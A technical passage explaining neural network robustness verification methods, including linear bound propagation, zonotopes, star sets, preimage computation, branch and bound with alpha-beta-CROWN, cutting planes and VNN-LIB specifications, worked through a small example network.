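The lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier needs the range of every hidden neuron before it can bound the margin. It usually computes these ranges the same way, with a separate substitution for each hidden layer. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one backward pass takes about as long as the gradient computation used in training. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a total on the order of m²·n³ operations, the same order as for a zonotope that keeps all its noise symbols.

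A verifier can also stop the substitution at an earlier layer and use the numerical ranges there, which saves time but loses precision. In networks whose layers don't form a simple chain, the order in which the verifier replaces neurons also affects the result (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*).

### The bound over a ball

The last step, minimising a linear formula over the input region, has a closed form when the region is a ball. If the formula is a·x + c and x ranges over all inputs within distance ε of x0 in the Lp norm, then

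minimum = a·x0 + c − ε·‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm. Under L∞, every input can move by ε in its worst direction at once, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Under L1, the changes to all inputs can total at most ε, and an attacker would apply the whole change to the input with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is that absolute weight. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

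In the example, the formula's value at (1, 0.5) is 0.95 and its weights add up to 2, so the bound is 0.95 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.35, as before. For a Euclidean ball of the same radius, the formula changes because x1 − x2 has the range 0.5 ± 0.3·√2, or about [0.08, 0.92], which makes r2 stable. The margin is then exactly 2·x2, and the bound is 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, the true minimum over the ball.

### When linear bounds and zonotopes differ

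Back-substitution and the zonotope both give a lower bound of 0.35 on the margin because this bound uses only the upper line of r2, which is the same in DeepPoly and DeepZ. They give different upper bounds on the margin because those use the lower line. DeepPoly replaces r2 with x1 − x2 and gets 2·x2, which is at most 1.6, the exact maximum. The zonotope's lower line has slope 0.9167 and gives 1.64.

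The difference grows with the size of the region. Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a network that has the same first hidden layer as the example, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. There, the true range of r1 + r2, which is logit A in the example network, is [0, 2]. The box gives [0, 4], the zonotope [−1, 3] and DeepPoly [0, 3].

If both lines always have the same slope, back-substitution gives exactly the zonotope's bounds, and the two methods differ only in the direction of the calculation. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, works this way, so comparing it with CROWN shows fairly directly how much allowing different slopes helps. On networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Zhang and colleagues certified changes 19 to 26% larger on average with CROWN, in roughly twice the time. Part of the extra time is unavoidable because CROWN needs separate weights for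 the lower and upper bounds, while equal slopes let one set serve for both. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses the equal-slope form in a cryptographic protocol that lets the owner of a network and the owner of an input compute a certificate together without revealing the network or the input to each other.

Zonotopes can give tighter bounds than DeepPoly on some problems. For example, the true minimum of ReLU(h) − 0.5·h over h in [−1, 1] is 0. DeepPoly bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, and either choice gives a lower bound of −0.5. The zonotope uses a slope of 0.5, which gives exactly 0.

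### Star sets and exact reachability

Both methods replace an unstable ReLU with something looser. An exact method splits the set at the bend instead, and for that it needs a representation that is still easy to handle after a cut. A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors v1, …, vm and a list of linear constraints on the variables α1, …, αm:

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, for all α with C·α ≤ d

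A zonotope is a star whose only constraints are that each variable lies in [−1, 1]. With general constraints, a star can represent any bounded convex set with flat faces. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose stars for ReLU networks because the two operations needed take little computation. An affine layer transforms only the centre and basis vectors, and cutting a star along a plane only adds one constraint.

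At an unstable ReLU, the algorithm splits the star into a part where the neuron's input is positive and a part where it is negative, and sets that neuron's coordinate to zero in the negative part. It does this for each unstable neuron in turn and passes all the pieces to the next layer. It identifies unstable neurons by computing each neuron's range with linear programs, which minimise or maximise a linear function under linear constraints. Standard software solves these programs exactly up to rounding.

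In the example network at ε = 0.3, write x1 = 1 + 0.3·α1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.3·α2. The only unstable ReLU is r2, and it bends where x1 = x2. The cut produces two stars:

- Where x1 ≥ x2, the margin of A over B is 2·x2, or 1 + 0.6·α2. Its minimum is 0.4.
- Where x1 ≤ x2, r2 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2. Its minimum is 1.4, at x1 = x2 = 0.7.

The true minimum over the square is therefore 0.4. The second piece is a corner with 1.4% of the square's area. The earlier bounds were off by 0.05 only because they used one line to cover both this corner and the rest of the square.

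Each unstable ReLU can double the number of stars, so a network with N hidden neurons may need up to 2^N stars. The actual number is usually much smaller, since many neurons are stable and many combinations of cuts produce empty sets. Tran and colleagues computed a reachable set of 421 stars for one property of a network with 300 hidden neurons.

### The complete set of counterexamples

When a lower bound on a margin is negative, the verdict is "unknown". Exact stars determine whether the property holds and which inputs violate it. Every output star has the same variables α as the input region, so the verifier can trace each output back to its input. To find the violating inputs, it adds the condition that the output is wrong to each output star's constraints, then applies the new constraints to the input region's centre and basis vectors. Together, the resulting input stars contain exactly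 the counterexamples in the region.

For the example network at ε = 1, the point (0, 0) is one counterexample, and the exact calculation finds the rest. Both ReLUs are unstable in this region, and the cuts leave three stars with nonzero area. In these stars, B scores higher than A wherever x2 is below 0, and C scores higher than A wherever x1 + x2 is below 0.1. Apart from ties, these are all the counterexamples, and they fill about a quarter of the region.

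Tran and colleagues did the same for a property that one of their networks violated. Of that network's 421 output stars, 60 reached the forbidden outputs, and the program used them to build the complete set of counterexamples in about a second. Random sampling can often find a single counterexample easily, as they note, but the complete set shows where the failures are and could supply examples for retraining. An exact reachable set also lets a user check other properties of the same region without repeating the main computation.

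### Approximate stars and the triangle relaxation

To avoid the exponential growth, an approximate star algorithm keeps a single star per layer. At an unstable ReLU, it introduces a new variable y for the output, with three constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ h and y ≤ u·(h − l)/(u − l)

Star sets enclose the ReLU graph in a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains it. DeepPoly has to drop one of the triangle's two lower lines because it substitutes formulas into one another. A star can keep both, and a linear program applies all the constraints together. For ReLU(h) − 0.5·h on [−1, 1], the triangle gives the correct minimum of 0. The lower bound on A − B in the example stays at 0.35 because the triangle has the same upper line as the other methods.

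The drawback is that the verifier must solve two linear programs to find each neuron's range, and these programs get larger with every layer because each unstable ReLU adds a variable and three constraints.

Tran and colleagues tested all these methods on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. On 17 verification problems, all involving true properties, exact stars were on average 19 times faster than the exact solver Reluplex. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It also favored exact stars, which ran on 90 processor cores while Reluplex could use only one. On a problem that Reluplex solved in 653 seconds, exact stars took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten.

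The results of the incomplete methods are more informative. The zonotope took about a tenth of a second per problem and proved 5 of the 17. DeepPoly proved 6, and approximate stars proved 16, typically in about six seconds. (DeepPoly took about as long, but this was a reimplementation in Tran and colleagues' own tool, which used linear programs to find the ranges of neurons, so its times say little about DeepPoly itself.)

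| Representation | Treatment of an unstable ReLU | Cost for L layers of p neurons | Range of A − B at ε = 0.3 | ACAS Xu problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Keeps only the range | Order of L·p² | [−0.2, 2.1] | Not tested |
| Zonotope | Two parallel lines | Order of L²·p³ | [0.35, 1.64] | 5 of 17 |
| Linear bounds | Two lines with separate slopes | Order of L²·p³ | [0.35, 1.6] | 6 of 17 |
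| Approximate star | Triangle | Two growing linear programs per neuron | [0.35, 1.6] | 16 of 17 |
| Exact stars | Splits the set | Up to 2^(L·p) stars | [0.4, 1.6] | 17 of 17 |

The triangle does not always improve results this much. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers and 140 neurons, Tran and colleagues measured the largest per-pixel change to one image that each method could certify. The zonotope reached 0.00248, DeepPoly 0.00255, approximate stars 0.00269 and exact stars 0.0036. The triangle closed only about a fifth of the gap between the zonotope and the exact answer. On networks with one hidden layer, the three approximate methods gave the same result, and the exact method exceeded its one-hour limit on all but the smallest network.

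### Images and relaxed stars

For images, writing a convolutional layer as an ordinary weight matrix wastes a lot of memory. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, avoid the matrix by representing the centre and basis vectors of a star as images. The program applies the convolution directly to each image, adding the bias only to the centre image, and the result is exact. Average pooling, which replaces each small block of pixels with its mean, works the same way.

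Max pooling keeps the largest pixel of each block, and which pixel is largest may depend on the variables. In the paper's example, one block has two candidates, 4 + α and 3, with α between −2 and 2. The exact method splits the star at α = −1, where the two are equal. The approximate method keeps one star and adds a variable β with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

Solving linear programs becomes the bottleneck at this size. Tran and colleagues estimate that finding the exact range of every pixel in a 224 × 224 image with 32 channels takes about ten hours if each linear program takes a hundredth of a second. Their software therefore first estimates the ranges from the range of each variable alone, ignoring the constraints that link the variables. This quick estimate rules out most of the candidates, and the software then solves linear programs only for the rest.

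A relaxed star applies the same idea to ReLUs. It solves linear programs for only some of the neurons, usually those with the widest estimated ranges, and uses the estimates for the rest. An estimated range can be too wide but never too narrow, so the result is still sound. The user can trade precision for speed by choosing how many linear programs to skip.

Tran and colleagues used ImageStars to verify robustness properties of VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers. They derived small input sets from particular attacks, so each result covers far fewer images than a full box around a photograph contains.

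### From outputs back to inputs

The complete set of counterexamples is a preimage, meaning all the inputs in a region X that lead to a given set of outputs. Backward reachability starts from a fixed output set and computes or encloses its preimage. It is easy to confuse with back-substitution, which moves only the formulas backwards and produces a bound on the outputs for a fixed input region.

INVPROP, from Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, encloses a preimage with flat cuts. For a chosen direction c, it looks for a lower bound on

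the minimum of c·x over all x in X for which f(x) lies in the output set

No input in the preimage can have a c·x below this bound, so the verifier can discard every input whose c·x is lower. Repeating this for several directions encloses the preimage. Each minimisation uses the triangle relaxation, but INVPROP works with the dual problem instead of calling a linear programming solver. Any permitted choice of multipliers in the dual gives a valid bound, which INVPROP can then tighten by adjusting the multipliers with gradient steps on a graphics processor.

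In ordinary bound propagation, a neuron's range depends only on earlier layers. Here the output condition also restricts the hidden neurons, and their tighter ranges further restrict the inputs, so repeating the process helps. For instance, suppose the output set in the example network with ε = 1 is "B scores at least as high as A". The input region allows x2 from −0.5 to 1.5, and the true preimage is the part where x2 is at most 0.

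- At first x1 − x2 lies in [−1.5, 2.5], so r2 ≤ 0.625·(x1 − x2) + 0.9375.
- The output condition requires r1 ≤ r2, and r1 is at least x1 + x2. Together these give 0.375·x1 + 1.625·x2 ≤ 0.9375.
- Since x1 is at least 0, x2 is at most 0.58.
- With this limit, x1 − x2 is at least −0.58. The upper line of r2 drops, and the same calculation gives x2 ≤ 0.26.
- Further rounds give 0.12 and 0.06, approaching the true limit of 0.

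Kotha and colleagues tested such rounds on a control problem, where the task was to find all the states from which a controller would steer a system into an obstacle. The rounds shrank the enclosure's volume relative to the true preimage by four orders of magnitude. INVPROP's enclosures were more than 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work and were computed 2.5 times faster.

The same idea can strengthen ordinary certificates. A verifier can assume that the region contains a counterexample by adding the constraint that the margin is at most zero, then use this constraint to tighten all the ranges. If the constraints contradict one another, no counterexample exists and the property is proved. α,β-CROWN now includes this technique.

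An enclosure of a preimage is an outer set, which contains every input that reaches the output set but may also contain inputs that miss it. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) also computes an inner set, which contains only inputs that reach the output set. The method alternates between bounding the outputs of a piece of the input region and using the output condition to shrink that piece, and it splits the pieces that remain undecided. It requires networks whose activations are Bernstein polynomials, because the coefficients of these polynomials directly bound their values.

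Albool and Shoukry tested it on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, and no run took more than three minutes. The inner set often covered more than 70% of the true preimage on the smaller networks, but about 2% on some of the largest. A competing method based on CROWN, given about the same amount of time, never found an inner set.

They also built a Bernstein network to imitate the last block and classifier of TinyBERT, a small language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. They then let one word vary in each of 43 sentences. BernBRS proved that the Bernstein network's classification stays the same for 6,320 of the 6,321 replacement words. In ordinary testing, TinyBERT's classification stayed the same for all 6,321, but the proofs apply only to the Bernstein network.

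Preimages are generally harder to compute than certificates. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) attribute the limited scale of provable methods to the problem's #P-hardness, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their method instead uses randomised decision trees to propose regions of inputs, and guarantees only with high probability that nearly all the inputs in them have the desired output.

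## What is done when the bounds are too loose to decide?

A zonotope or a backward linear bound is enough to certify the example network at ε = 0.3, but neither is enough at ε = 0.45. There, both put the lower bound on the margin of A over B at −0.10, although the true minimum is 0.10, so the verifier returns "unknown". It can then tighten the relaxation or divide the problem into smaller ones. The leading tools do both rather than simply compute the exact answer, which can take exponential time.

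### Why exact answers are expensive

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the solver of that name, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution, in this case a counterexample, is easy to check, but no known method finds one in polynomial time whenever one exists, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

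The proof translates another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. A compact version of the argument gives the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network's output is a sum of penalties:

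- For each clause, one ReLU outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "a or not b or c", this is ReLU(b − a − c).
- For each variable a, the network adds a − ReLU(2a − 1). This is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between, so it penalises values that are neither true nor false.

The network's output is never negative, and it reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause of the 3-SAT formula is true. A verifier that decides whether the output stays positive over the box therefore decides whether the formula has a solution. Since the network is only about as large as the formula, a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

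Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification remains NP-complete even when no hidden layer has more than four neurons. They also consider applying one such network repeatedly, with each output used as the next input, as in a control loop. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, they construct a network of width 4 that simulates the machine step by step when applied this way.

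The construction stores the machine's tape, a string of zeros and ones, in real numbers. Bournez and colleagues write the tape in base 4 and use only the digits 1 and 3. This leaves a gap between numbers that start with different digits, so a continuous function can read the first digit. Ordinary binary would not work because 0.0111… and 0.1 are different tapes but the same number. An input region is a full box, however, and almost none of its points are valid tapes. One of the network's four outputs therefore flags invalid tapes by rising above zero permanently once the simulation reads an invalid digit.

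How hard it is to decide whether the network can reach a given set of states within T steps then depends on how the problem states T:

- If T is a row of tally marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is a binary number, a short problem can allow exponentially many steps, and the problem is NEXP-complete. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.
- If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case.

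Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for certification grows with depth or the number of steps, not with width. They prove that verification with a small tolerance is NP-complete at width 6 for sigmoid, tanh and other common smooth activations. All these results concern the worst case, and the hard networks in the proofs are built to simulate computers. A trained network may be much easier to verify, which is why practical verifiers are worth building.

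### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but using it for every ReLU can still give a loose result. In the example network, logit A is r1 + r2, and both network inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The true maximum of logit A is 2, but a linear program with a triangle for each ReLU gives 3. It reaches this value at the input (1, 0), where both ReLUs receive 1 and should output 1. Each ReLU has an input range of [−2, 2], so the upper side of its triangle allows 1.5.

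The triangles ignore the fact that the two ReLUs cannot both receive large inputs. If x1 + x2 is 2, then both x1 and x2 are 1, and x1 − x2 is 0. A relaxation that considers the two neurons together can include the constraint

r1 + r2 ≤ 2

which every real input satisfies and which gives the correct maximum.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues computed exact solutions to the tightest convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately, using more than 22 CPU-years on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between the largest input changes that verifiers could certify and the smallest at which attacks succeeded. Better algorithms for the same relaxation therefore could not have helped much, and progress had to come from considering neurons together or from splitting the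 problem into cases.

Multi-neuron relaxations use constraints like r1 + r2 ≤ 2 on small groups of neurons. The number of possible groups is enormous, and larger groups have more complicated constraints, so a verifier can use only some of the constraints.

Semidefinite relaxations link neurons through their products. The equation r = ReLU(h) is equivalent to r ≥ 0, r ≥ h and r·(r − h) = 0. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. This often gives tight bounds, especially when the input set is a Euclidean ball, but *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons. *(DNN)^2* (Rosen, 2026) adds non-negativity constraints. The resulting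 bounds were consistently tighter than the standard semidefinite bounds and often exact.

Joint relaxations are also limited if they work layer by layer. Suppose a first layer computes p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1]. One of the two is always zero, so the possible pairs (p, q) form an L shape. The smallest convex set containing the L is a triangle that also contains (0.5, 0.5). If the next layer computes the smaller of p and q, which is p − ReLU(p − q), the true output is always 0, but the triangle also gives 0.5 as a possible output. No convex enclosure of the first layer's outputs can avoid this, however many neurons it considers together. Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem, because p is zero throughout one half and q is zero throughout the other.

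### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is a systematic way to make such splits. The verifier keeps a list of undecided subproblems, which at first contains only the whole input region, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, because it contains no counterexample. This is called pruning.
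3. Otherwise, run the network on some promising inputs. If one of them gets a different prediction, stop with the verdict "refuted".
4. If none does, split the subproblem into two and add both parts to the list.

An empty list means that the property is proved. If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown".

A branch-and-bound verifier can split either an input's range or an unstable ReLU into its active and inactive cases. Exact star-set analysis splits ReLUs in the same way, and neither resulting subproblem needs a relaxation for that neuron. But exact analysis splits at every unstable neuron, while branch and bound stops splitting a subproblem once its bound is tight enough to decide it.

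For the example network at ε = 0.45, the calculation for A over B is:

- x1 lies in [0.55, 1.45] and x2 in [0.05, 0.95].
- x1 + x2 lies in [0.6, 2.4], so r1 is stable. x1 − x2 lies in [−0.4, 1.4], so r2 is unstable.
- The upper line is r2 ≤ 0.7778·(x1 − x2) + 0.3111. Substituting it gives a margin of at least 0.2222·x1 + 1.7778·x2 − 0.3111.
- The minimum of this formula is −0.10, at (0.55, 0.05). The network's actual margin there is 0.10, so the point is not a counterexample.
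- The verifier splits r2. If x1 − x2 is at least zero, the margin is 2·x2, which is at least 0.10.
- If x1 − x2 is at most zero, r2 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.60.

Both bounds are positive, so A scores higher than B throughout the square. A's margin over C is 0.5·r1 − 0.05, which is at least 0.25, so the prediction is certified.

Splitting an input can also work here, but the choice of input matters. Halving the range of x2 proves the property with no further splits, while halving the range of x1 leaves one half with a lower bound of −0.03, so that half must be split again. In a large network, a poor sequence of choices can multiply the work, and the number of subproblems is exponential in the worst case.

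Verifiers usually split inputs when there are only a few, such as the five in ACAS Xu, and neurons when the input is an image. They choose which input or neuron to split by estimating how much each candidate would improve the bound. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) compared two such estimates on ACAS Xu in *Out of the Shadows*. Their verifier needed 8,580 subproblems on average when it used the gradient of the network at the centre of the region, and 620 when it used the gradient of the size of the output enclosure. The second estimate led to fewer subproblems because it directly measures how much each input range or ReLU error widens the enclosure.

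When a network controls a system over many steps, the method in *Closing the Loop* (2026) can also split the system's state at an intermediate step, which tightens all the enclosures that depend on that state. It uses a gradient of the bound to score splits of both states and neurons.

### Optimised slopes and multipliers

Branch and bound needs bounds that are tight and quick to compute, because it may compute millions of them. α-CROWN improves on CROWN by adjusting the slope of each unstable ReLU's lower bounding line. Since every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the program can increase the bound with gradient steps and stop at any step with a sound result.

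For ReLU(h) − 0.5·h on [−1, 1], DeepPoly's fixed slopes gave a lower bound of −0.5, while the true minimum is 0. With an adjustable slope α, the lower bound is (α − 0.5)·h, whose minimum is −|α − 0.5|. Gradient steps move α towards 0.5, which raises this minimum towards 0. The bound of −0.10 in the example does not improve, because it depends on the upper line of r2, which has no free slope.

Chiu and colleagues point out that if a layer's ReLU inputs really can take any values in a box, some choice of slopes gives the exact minimum for that layer. The remaining looseness comes from the box.

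β-CROWN adds a way to use the constraints that splits create. In the second subproblem above, the bound of 0.60 comes from the input (0.55, 0.05). But that input violates the condition x1 ≤ x2, so it doesn't belong to this subproblem at all. β-CROWN adds the condition to the formula with a multiplier β, which must not be negative:

x1 + x2 + β·(x1 − x2)

Within the subproblem, x1 − x2 is at most zero, so the new term can only lower the value. The minimum of the formula over the whole square is therefore a valid lower bound for the subproblem for any β. This bound is 0.60 when β = 0. When β = 1, the formula becomes 2·x1, whose minimum is 1.10, the exact answer. The program adjusts the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps.

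This lets a verifier handle split constraints without a linear programming solver, using only operations that run well on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which combines both techniques with branch and bound, can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

### Cutting planes

The constraint r1 + r2 ≤ 2 is a cutting plane, or cut, which is a linear inequality that removes part of a relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network. Multipliers can enforce cuts as well as splits. The system GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed-integer programming solver, a general tool for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. These solvers are too slow for large networks, so a later system, BICCOS, derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself.

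Suppose the search proves that no counterexample has the first neuron active and the second inactive. Let z1 and z2 be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Then every counterexample satisfies

z1 + (1 − z2) ≤ 1

The verifier can add this inequality to all the other subproblems, so it doesn't have to rule out the same combination again. Such a cut may remove real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour the search has already shown to be safe.

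In 2022, state-of-the-art verifiers either encoded the whole problem with tight multi-neuron relaxations or ran branch and bound with loose, fast bounds. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches, as the systems that use cutting planes also do.

### Using the unsafe outputs to shrink the input region

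Splitting divides the region into pieces but keeps all of it. A verifier can also remove the inputs that its bounds have already proved safe, even if the bounds are too loose to verify the whole region. Koller and colleagues do this with zonotopes. A zonotope is a projection of a cube with one dimension for each noise symbol. The input region and the output enclosure are different projections of the same cube, so a condition on the outputs translates directly into a condition on the inputs.

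For the example network at ε = 0.45, the zonotope calculation gives

- x1 = 1 + 0.45·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.45·e2
- A − B = 0.956 + 0.1·e1 + 0.8·e2 − 0.156·e3

where e3 represents the error from the unstable ReLU. A counterexample needs A − B ≤ 0. Since e3 is at most 1, this is possible only if

0.1·e1 + 0.8·e2 ≤ −0.8

Because e1 is at least −1, e2 can be at most −0.875, and because e2 is at least −1, e1 can be at most 0. Any counterexample must therefore lie in the rectangle where x1 runs from 0.55 to 1.0 and x2 from 0.05 to about 0.106, which covers 3% of the original square. In this rectangle x1 − x2 is always positive, so r2 is stable and the margin is exactly 2·x2, which is at least 0.10. The refinement therefore proves the property without splitting.

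INVPROP, described in the previous section, also uses output conditions to narrow the inputs, but it optimises a separate bound for each direction. Koller and colleagues use only matrix operations. They estimate the ranges of the noise symbols under the new constraints one at a time, as in the calculation above. Computing the exact ranges would require linear programs. On 45 ACAS Xu problems, using the exact ranges reduced the average number of subproblems only from 277.6 to 277.0, but increased the average time from 1 second to 823 seconds.

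The verifier can also use the noise symbols to find counterexamples. It picks the symbol values that push the output enclosure furthest into the unsafe set, finds the corresponding input and runs the network on it. On safenlp, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, this method refuted 647 properties within 50 iterations, while the fast gradient sign method refuted 257.

Koller and colleagues tested the refinement on eight benchmarks from the 2024 neural network verification competition. It reduced the average number of subproblems on all of them, by 60% on ACAS Xu and 65% on safenlp.

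| Benchmark | Average subproblems without / with refinement | Average time without / with | Properties proved without / with | Properties refuted without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 1,611 / 652 | 0.7 s / 0.8 s | 138 / 138 | 47 / 47 |
| safenlp (sentences) | 4,402 / 1,529 | 1.6 s / 0.3 s | 298 / 311 | 575 / 652 |
| cora (images) | 3.5 / 1 | 4.9 s / 0.1 s | 18 / 18 | 54 / 128 |
| tllverifybench (two inputs) | 118 / 111 | 18.7 s / 36.1 s | 15 / 15 | 17 / 17 |

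Across the eight benchmarks, the refinement settled 168 additional properties, refuting 155 and proving 13. Because the refinement takes time, it made the verifier slower on average for networks with very few inputs, where plain splitting already works well.

### Clipping with constraints the verifier already has

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) brought a similar idea to α,β-CROWN to address a weakness in how verifiers use branch and bound. Each split restricts the inputs, which should narrow the ranges of all the hidden neurons and tighten their relaxations. But there are so many hidden neurons that existing implementations compute their ranges once, at the start, and afterwards improve only the bound on the final output.

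Clip-and-Verify narrows the ranges of the hidden neurons using linear constraints that the verifier has already computed. One of these constraints comes from the lower bound on the margin, which in the example is 0.2222·x1 + 1.7778·x2 − 0.3111. The property holds wherever this formula is positive, so only the rest of the square needs further work. Splits on neurons supply more such constraints.

Relaxed clipping is the faster but less precise of the method's two versions. It shrinks the input box to the smallest box that still contains all the undecided inputs. In the example, this gives the same small rectangle as the zonotope calculation. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers and up to 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while recomputing all the bounds can take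 10 seconds.

Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself and tightens each neuron's range separately. To minimise a·x + c over a box subject to g·x + h ≤ 0, it introduces a single multiplier β, as β-CROWN does. The bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of β with breakpoints at −ai/gi, so sorting the breakpoints finds the exact maximum. In the subproblem with x1 ≤ x2 above, the breakpoints are −1 and 1, and β = 1 gives the exact bound of 1.10 without gradient steps. With several constraints, the program optimises one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues found that a commercial linear programming solver, stopped after ten iterations, was about 880 times slower and similarly accurate.

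On a benchmark about the stability of control systems, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each subproblem takes more work with clipping. On another benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but increased the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping was faster, at about 1,200 seconds.

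The extra precision mattered most on the hardest problems. One task was to prove that a controller for a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone is stable. α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping, after examining 1.1 billion subproblems. For a larger region of states, only complete clipping succeeded, in 29 hours.

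On image classifiers, the gains are smaller. The table shows the percentage of inputs that Zhou and colleagues could certify when each pixel can change by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The last column is an upper bound on the percentage any verifier could certify.

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
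| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |

Cuts account for most of the improvement on these three networks. On the MNIST network, they nearly close the gap to the upper bound. On CNN-B-Adv, the largest of the three, about 14% of inputs remain undecided even with every technique combined.

### Tighter shapes for Euclidean balls

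All these refinements still depend on ranges for individual neurons, which fit a Euclidean ball badly. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the factor is 28.

SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method, keeps an ellipsoid alongside the box and uses semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds that hold wherever the two overlap. It saves computation by requiring the ellipsoid's axes to line up with the individual neurons. Multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, so at every layer the method encloses the result in a larger, aligned ellipsoid. The enlargement is modest in networks trained to limit how much each layer can stretch its inputs, but can be large in others.

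Chiu and colleagues' new version keeps the tilted shape. For a Euclidean ball of inputs, this shape describes the inputs to the first layer's ReLUs exactly, and the only errors at later layers are those carried forward from earlier ones. The method also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to fit the smaller set. Checking the full semidefinite condition would take too long, so the program checks a simpler condition that implies it and runs well on a graphics processor.

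On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without limits on how much they could amplify input changes, the new method increased certified accuracy by between 17% and 57.5% over the best earlier methods. With branch and bound, the increase was between 27% and 63.5%.

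## How many classes are checked at once?

Each refinement in the previous section tightens the bound on one margin. To certify a prediction among K classes, a verifier must show that K − 1 margins are positive over the same input region. That means nine margins for handwritten digits and 999 for a network with a thousand classes. In practice, verifiers share most of the early computation among all the wrong classes, then spend their remaining time on the few that are still undecided.

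### One margin per wrong class

Write m_j(x) for the margin over class j at the input x. The prediction stays the same throughout a region X if

m_j(x) > 0 for every wrong class j and every x in X

The order in which classes and inputs are checked doesn't matter, so a verifier can take one class at a time and prove that its margin is positive over the whole region. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, call a network j-robust if class j's score stays below the original class's score throughout the region. They state that a network is robust exactly when it is j-robust for every wrong class j, and remark that this is straightforward but that nobody seemed to have written it down before. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, express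 the same condition using the overall margin, which is the smallest of the K − 1 margins at x.

All the proofs have to cover the same region. If they cover regions of different sizes around the same input, they certify the prediction only on the smallest one.

### Writing the property down

A counterexample needs only one wrong class to catch up. The negation of "every margin is positive everywhere" is therefore a disjunction, a list of conditions joined by "or". For the example network, a counterexample is an input in the region where B scores at least as high as A, or C does. (A tie counts, because A must be strictly ahead.)

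Most verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB, which describes the counterexamples instead of the property. If no input fits the description, the property is proved. The network itself is in a separate file. For the example at ε = 0.2, the main part of a VNN-LIB file could look like this:

```
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.8) (<= X[0] 1.2)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.3) (<= X[1] 0.7)))
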